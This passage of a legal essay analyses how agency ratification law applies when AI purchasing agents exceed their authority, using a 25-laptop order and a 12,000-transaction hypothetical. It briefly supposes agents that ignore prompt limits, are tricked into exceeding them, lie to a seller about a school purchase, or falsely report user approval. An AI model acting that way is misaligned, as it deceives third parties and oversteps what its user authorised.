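The laptop owner could check their one order in a minute. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who runs the American Arbitration Association, wrote a paper with Hoffman about what happens when there are thousands of orders. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the association's summary of the paper, predicts that courts will apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

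In one of their hypotheticals, a company gives a purchasing agent broad authority, and the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that requires the company to indemnify the suppliers for certain losses. Nobody notices on Monday, and staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman argues that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act ratifies all of it, including terms they never saw, and that the defence of "I didn't know" is open to a charge of "willful blindness".

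The suppliers may not need ratification here. If the agent's broad authority included negotiating terms, the clause already binds the company. The configuration error may even help the suppliers, because actual authority rests on what the principal told the agent. A company that wrongly sets its software to accept indemnities is in much the same position as one that prints the wrong instruction in its staff manual. Ratification matters only if the agent broke a rule the company had set and the suppliers can't rely on apparent authority or an attribution rule.

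Suppose the company knows on Monday that the agent bought many things, that every purchase had terms, and that nobody has read them. Hoffman would treat this as enough. But every large company with human buyers knows that its managers have not read most of its contracts. If that counted as knowing each term, or as taking the risk of each term, §4.06 would protect only principals small enough to read all their contracts.

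Wilful blindness usually means suspecting something and taking care not to confirm it. A company that believes its agent is following the rules suspects nothing, and when its warehouse unloads the goods, it does not knowingly accept the benefit of an *unauthorized* act. According to Page's treatise, a principal who sells goods similarly does not ratify an agent's contract merely by delivering under it, unless the principal knew of the contract.

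The suppliers would do better to argue that the company had reason to investigate. Whether it did depends on details the hypothetical leaves out. Placing 12,000 orders over a weekend would be a reason to investigate if the agent normally places 300, but not if 12,000 is normal. A supplier's email thanking the company for agreeing to the indemnity would also be a warning, as would an earlier error of the same kind.

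The company's ignorance of the clause also matters only if the clause is material. An indemnity is hardly material in an order for printer paper, but it could matter more than the price in an order for industrial chemicals. A principal who ratifies knowing the material facts is bound by the minor terms as well, so the company might have ratified the paper order on Monday but not the chemicals order, even though its staff treated them identically. That would make the class action that McCormack and Hoffman foresee harder to run.

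Automated contract review does favour their view. At ten minutes a contract, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read all 12,000, and no court would expect that. But a program can search them for indemnity clauses very quickly. As checking becomes easier, courts may expect companies to do more of it, and a company that uses software to sign contracts will struggle to explain why it didn't also use software to check them. Even so, failing to check is carelessness, which does not necessarily amount to consent.

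Once somebody finds the clause, the company knows what it is accepting. If it then keeps taking deliveries under the same contracts without objecting, a court could easily find that it has ratified them, including the clause. *Martin v. Hickman* suggests that there would be no ratification for goods the company had already used up by then, although it would still have to pay something for them.

Hoffman worries that if "my agent did it, not me" were a complete defence, companies would strategically use agents more aggressively and disclaim more broadly. A defence of ignorance could also tempt them to avoid finding out what their agents had agreed to. That is a good reason to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a weaker reason to treat all ignorance that way.

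Hoffman raises his worry in reply to Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*. American law students learn that contracts depend on what people say and do, not on what they privately mean. Toomey argues that if this were true, two language models exchanging the right words would make a contract even though no one meant anything by them, and he sees no reason for courts to enforce the result. In his view, the only good justifications for enforcing contracts refer to people's mental states, and courts look at outward behaviour because it is evidence of those states. Hoffman agrees with much of the theory but thinks the example is too easy. In the disputes he expects, a person authorized the agent but not the transaction, and a supplier has shipped real goods.

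Ratification fits Toomey's theory fairly well. Once a manager reads a contract and approves it, a person has agreed to its terms, and it no longer matters that a program negotiated them. The theory also suggests that a court shouldn't take a company's word that it didn't know, because any company facing a large claim would be tempted to say the same. The court should look at who opened which messages, what the invoices showed and whether similar errors had happened before. If this evidence confirms that nobody knew or suspected anything, the company did not consent on Monday. The suppliers may still have a strong claim based on their reliance, but they should have to argue it on that basis, without pretending that the company later agreed to the clause.

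### A missed chance to correct the order

Diana Stern and Dazza Greenwood, writing for Stanford Law School in 2025, suggested that providers of shopping agents could create better evidence of consent. Section 10(2) of UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, lets people cancel certain mistaken transactions if the program they dealt with gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Stern and Greenwood therefore advised providers to build in such an opportunity. A customer who then leaves an error uncorrected has, they wrote, "arguably adopted the transaction as final".

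One of their examples is a bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Section 10(2) doesn't seem to cover this, because it applies only when an individual makes the error while dealing with a program that belongs to "another person". The official comment confirms that the section means human error. A typical case would be a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated order form, with no human there to notice before the goods ship. The comment calls a program's mistake a "system error" and generally leaves it to the law of mistake. Kerr read the section the same way in 1999 and complained that nothing in the statute dealt with a program that works properly but makes a purchase its user never intended.

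Section 10(2) does not protect the laptop owner, because the owner's instruction was correct and the owner's own agent got the order wrong. The section protects only individuals, so an incorporated business could not use it anyway.

Some states have changed the wording. The *Maine Revised Statutes* refer to the electronic agent "of a person", which could include the user's own agent, but the individual must still have made the error. Nevada's *NRS 719.270* omits the words "by the individual", so it might cover an error that a shopper's agent made while ordering from a seller's website. It is unclear whether either legislature intended this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the uniform text even more broadly, as a right to cancel an agent's purchase "even if the user made the error". But the official comment treats section 10(2) as covering only the user's own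 errors.

Even where the section applies, losing the right to cancel is different from ratifying. According to the official comment, if the program offered a chance to correct the error, the user cannot rely on section 10(2), and other law governs the error's effect. The user can still argue mistake or that the agent had no authority.

Stern and Greenwood's advice is still useful for getting evidence. If a screen shows the owner "25 laptops, $20,000" before the order goes out and the owner clicks "confirm", the owner has authorized the order and there is nothing to ratify. A chance to cancel after the order goes out could lead to ratification by silence, but only if the owner knows about the order and how the seller will interpret the silence. The owner could learn both from an email that lists the laptops and the price and explains that the order becomes final on Friday unless the owner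 cancels. The seller would still have to show that the owner read the email, or at least had good reason to.

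## What the seller can do before and after the user decides

Until the owner decides, the seller does not know whether it has sold 25 laptops. (This assumes that the program exceeded its authority and that the seller cannot show apparent authority. Under an attribution rule, the owner would owe the $20,000 from the start.) The wait can cost the seller money, because the owner can watch the market before choosing.

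### The price of waiting

The laptop order illustrates DeMott's comparison between ratification and an option. Suppose the owner can use or resell all 25 laptops, which the agent ordered at $800 each, and their market price when the owner decides is equally likely to be $900 or $700. At $900, the owner ratifies and gets $22,500 worth of laptops for $20,000, a gain of $2,500. At $700, the owner disowns the order and avoids a $2,500 loss. The right to choose is therefore worth $1,250 to the owner on average, before subtracting other costs such as the time spent arguing about the order.

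That $1,250 comes from the seller. If the order had bound both sides from the start, the seller would have had equal chances of missing out on $2,500 and of selling for $2,500 more than the laptops were worth. Because the owner can choose whether to be bound, the seller keeps only the risk of missing out.

The choice is worth more when prices can change more. If prices could rise or fall by $200 a laptop, the choice would be worth $2,500. Longer waits usually allow bigger price changes, so a rule that makes the owner decide sooner helps the seller even if the owner can still say no.

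A seller who knows that the agent has exceeded its limit can also gamble, by shipping nothing and hoping that the user still wants the deal. But the principal, here the user, decides whether and when to ratify, so DeMott thinks the principal keeps the overall advantage.

### Withdrawal and other cut-offs

Under §4.05 of the Third Restatement, a ratification is ineffective if it comes after events that would make it unfair to the third party. In *Wille v. Lutnick*, federal appeals judge Richardson (2025) set out the Second Restatement's versions of such limits. The case concerned a rule that keeps people 50 yards away from Hawaii's spinner dolphins. The plaintiffs, whose livelihoods depended on access to the dolphins, argued that the official who signed the rule had no power to issue it. The agency's head then ratified the rule, and the court upheld the ratification.

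According to Richardson, a principal cannot ratify after the third party has told the principal or the agent that it is withdrawing. If the price rises to $900 and the laptop seller cancels before the owner ratifies, the owner loses the $2,500 gain. But the owner has just as much reason to hurry. If each side is equally likely to act first, the owner's choice is worth $625 instead of $1,250. Withdrawal doesn't help the seller when the price falls, because the seller then wants the sale to go ahead.

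The seller also has to know that the order was unauthorized, and an order for 25 laptops looks normal. Even a seller who finds out may unknowingly withdraw too late, because under American law the owner can ratify without telling the seller. An owner who emailed a colleague "fine, keep the order" on Monday can produce that email to defeat a withdrawal the seller makes on Tuesday. If the price falls instead, the owner can keep quiet about the email and hope the seller never finds it.

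The third party can also escape if circumstances have changed so much that holding it to the deal would be unfair. A rise from $800 to $900 probably isn't enough, since anyone who sells at a fixed price accepts some risk that prices will rise. If a factory fire had doubled the price of laptops while the owner was deciding, the seller would have a much better argument.

Finally, a principal cannot ratify after a deadline if doing so would take away a right the other side has already gained. Richardson's example is a 1994 Supreme Court case in which the Federal Election Commission filed a petition without the Solicitor General's permission. He gave it more than 120 days after the filing deadline, which was too late. Similarly, if the shop's $800 offer was open only until Friday, the owner probably cannot ratify Friday's order on Monday.

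### English and German rules

English law gives the seller no right to withdraw before ratification. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Further Reading*, a student reading list, traces the rule to *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), in which a company director accepted Lambert's offer without authority. Lambert tried to withdraw, but the company then ratified the acceptance and held him to the contract. Under this rule, ratification dates back to the original act, so a contract already existed when Lambert tried to withdraw. If the laptop seller cancels at $900, the owner can therefore still enforce the sale by ratifying it within a reasonable time.

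In Germany, the seller can demand an answer. If the owner does not reply within two weeks, the law treats the silence as a refusal, and the owner can no longer ratify. If laptop prices can move by only $50 in two weeks, the owner's choice is worth $625, even if the owner takes the full two weeks.

UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, combines a deadline with a right to withdraw. The commentary explains that otherwise only the principal could speculate on the market.

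| Rules | Can the seller withdraw before ratification? | How long does the user have? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Third Restatement) | Yes, apparently even if the seller knew that the agent lacked authority | Until ratifying would be unfair to the seller |
| England | No | A reasonable time |
| Germany | Yes, if the seller did not know that the agent lacked authority | Two weeks after the seller demands an answer |
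| UNIDROIT | Yes, if the seller neither knew nor should have known | A reasonable period set by the seller |

An American seller can get much of the German protection by emailing the user a deadline, such as "please confirm by Friday, or we will cancel the order", because the seller may withdraw at any time before ratification. The German rule is still better for the seller when a user claims to have ratified privately, because German law requires the user to tell the agent or the seller.

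None of these deadlines binds the owner to an unwanted sale. An earlier version of the *Principles of European Contract Law*, another set of model rules, could bind the owner to an unwanted sale because it treated a failure to answer in time as ratification. DeMott reports that the later Draft Common Frame of Reference reversed this. The earlier rule would be harsh on an owner whose AI agent received the seller's demand and never passed it on.

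### Adopting the whole order

The seller might have offered $800 a laptop only because the order was for 25, which helps explain why §4.07 does not let the owner keep just 20. UNIDROIT treats a partial ratification as a proposal to change the contract, and the third party may refuse the change. Under the cases behind California's jury instruction, collected in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a principal similarly may not "split an agency transaction".

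The rule also limits speculation. Suppose the agent bought 15 laptops of one model and 10 of another, all at $800 each, and the first model rises to $900 while the second falls to $700. An owner who could choose would keep only the first 15 and gain $1,500. Having to take all 25 reduces the gain to $500, because the other 10 have lost $1,000 in value.

Ratifying the whole transaction includes accepting responsibility for how the agent got it. According to a comment to §4.07, if an agent's unauthorized statements persuaded the third party to agree, a principal who ratifies is bound by the legal consequences of those statements. This could catch many users of AI agents by surprise. If the program got the price by telling the seller that the laptops were for a school, an owner who keeps the order may have to answer for the lie. (As with other material facts, an owner who did not know about the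 lie may be able to escape the ratification.)

Section 4.08 protects a seller who relies on an apparent ratification. If the owner writes "all approved, please ship" and the seller turns away another buyer as a result, a court may bar (estop) the owner from denying the ratification. This matters most when the price has fallen to $700 and the owner has changed their mind. But the message has to come from the owner. The seller would be unwise to rely on an AI agent that writes "my user has approved this order", because the agent is only making another claim about its own authority.

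### Nobody to sue for exceeding authority

A seller who deals with a human agent can also sue the agent for acting without authority. Someone who claims to act for a principal implicitly promises that they have authority to do so, a promise known as the implied warranty of authority. UNIDROIT's version entitles the seller to whatever it would have gained from a valid contract, unless it knew or should have known that the agent lacked authority.

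If a human assistant had ordered the laptops and the owner had disowned the order after the price fell to $700, the seller could therefore claim $2,500 from the assistant, which is exactly the gain it lost through the owner's choice. The warranty puts the seller where a binding contract would have put it, provided the assistant can pay. The owner can still speculate on the price, but the assistant bears the resulting loss instead of the seller.

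A program has no money and no one can sue it, so the seller bears the loss. Chopra and White reply that people seldom rely on claims against agents anyway, which is probably right for a single laptop order. Few sellers would sue a human office assistant over $2,500, and apparent authority often makes such a suit unnecessary.

Their reply is less convincing for software that places thousands of orders. Brokers who risk personal liability have a reason to check their instructions even if nobody sues, but the threat of liability does not make a program more careful. The lack of a claim against the agent also affects other rules. Dutch law, for instance, sometimes makes a third party accept a partial ratification to reduce its losses and claim the rest from the agent, which it cannot do if the agent is a program.

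Chopra and White suggest that the third party might instead sue the designer under product liability law. This looks difficult in the laptop case. American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and the seller has lost only the profit on a sale. The seller also usually has no contract with the developer. The owner may well have one, but has little loss to claim for after disowning the order.

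In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, Rasmusen (2001) asks of unauthorized contracts what one might ask after an accident, namely who could have avoided the loss most cheaply. The owner could have put a $16,000 cap on the payment card, and the developer could have built a cap into the agent. The seller could not have known there was a limit. This strongly supports making the owner or the developer pay, but it does little to justify letting the owner wait to see where prices go before deciding whether to ratify. The analysis would be different if the seller could see the limit.

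### What the parties can arrange in advance

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show sellers an agent's limits. The user would issue the agent a digitally signed credential that identifies both of them and lists what the agent may do. A shop could check the credential and reject a $20,000 order from an agent with a $16,000 limit. A limit typed into a prompt is much weaker, because the agent may ignore it, an attacker may trick the agent into exceeding it, and the seller never sees it.

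But a seller who can see that a buyer will pay up to $16,000 has less reason to offer the laptops for $15,000. A credential could avoid this by showing only whether an order is within the limit. Credentials also work better for prices and quantities than for vague instructions, since the shop could not easily learn from one what the owner means by "decent laptops". A seller who accepts an order that exceeds a visible limit will find it hard to claim that it trusted the agent's authority.

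Confirmation steps can catch some of what limits miss. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Goodwin, recommends asking the user to approve unusual sellers or amounts before the order goes out. The firm admits that making users review the terms of every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive. Users who have to approve everything may also stop reading what they approve.

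A seller that informs the agent has not necessarily informed the user. In *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, Pinsent Masons warns that under British consumer law, giving an AI agent information about cancellation and returns is probably not enough, because the consumer has to understand it. The firm suggests requiring agents to send back the consumer's confirmation. That helps only if the agent reports the confirmation truthfully, so a message directly from the consumer would be better evidence.

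The parties could also agree on a deadline, such as two days, after which the user can no longer object. This would leave the user little time to speculate. But an agent that had no authority to buy the laptops probably had no authority to accept the deadline either, so the user should agree to it personally, for example when opening an account with the shop. Even then, a court might not enforce a very short deadline against a consumer who never saw the alert.

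The same problem affects Pinsent Masons' advice that retailers put provisions on authority, ratification and liability into their terms of sale. A term that treats accepting delivery as ratifying the order cannot give the agent the authority it needs to agree to that term. Sellers might do better to get the company that runs the agent to promise to pay whenever the agent exceeds its limits, which would replace the missing warranty of authority. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk of authorization disputes to the platform by contract, though smaller ones may lack the bargaining power.

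Good records make all of these arrangements easier to enforce. UNC School of Government's *516.15 Agency Ratification*, a model jury instruction for North Carolina, cites *IO Moonwalkers v. Banc of America Merchant Services*, in which electronic signing records helped to prove ratification by showing that a company had received and reviewed a contract. For the laptops, the useful records would be the owner's instruction, the order, the alert and whatever the owner did after opening it. But these records may not help the seller. A log containing "at most $16,000" is strong evidence that the agent had no authority, and a log that shows only that an alert was delivered does not prove that anyone read it. The user or the platform will usually hold the records, so the seller may not see them until a lawsuit.

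### Disputing the payment

A user who wants their money back may go to their bank or card issuer instead of the seller. Payment law determines whether the bank or card issuer must return the money, while contract and agency law determine whether the user owes it to the seller.

Goodwin explains that American payment rules often favour the bank. If a consumer gives an agent the credentials to transfer money from their account, Regulation E presumes that the transfers are authorized, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. For commercial payment orders and wire transfers, a bank that follows an agreed security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer to an unauthorized payment. So the laptop owner might be unable to recover the $20,000 from the bank but still have a good claim against the seller, because there was never a binding contract.

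Consumers who pay by credit card can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the seller usually loses the payment through a chargeback. Goodwin worries that consumers will dispute charges simply because they dislike what their agent chose. But a chargeback does not cancel a contract, so a seller with a binding contract could still sue for the price.

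Payment is also weaker evidence of ratification when the agent makes it. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, an agent buys some goods at too high a price, and the principal ratifies by paying the seller's bill without objection. An AI agent with a stored card typically pays when it places the order. That payment is part of the unauthorized act, so it cannot show that the user later approved the purchase.

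What the user tells the card issuer may be more revealing. A user who has read the order and then complains that "the seller sent the wrong model" is relying on the contract, as with a return under the seller's 30-day policy, and may have ratified it.
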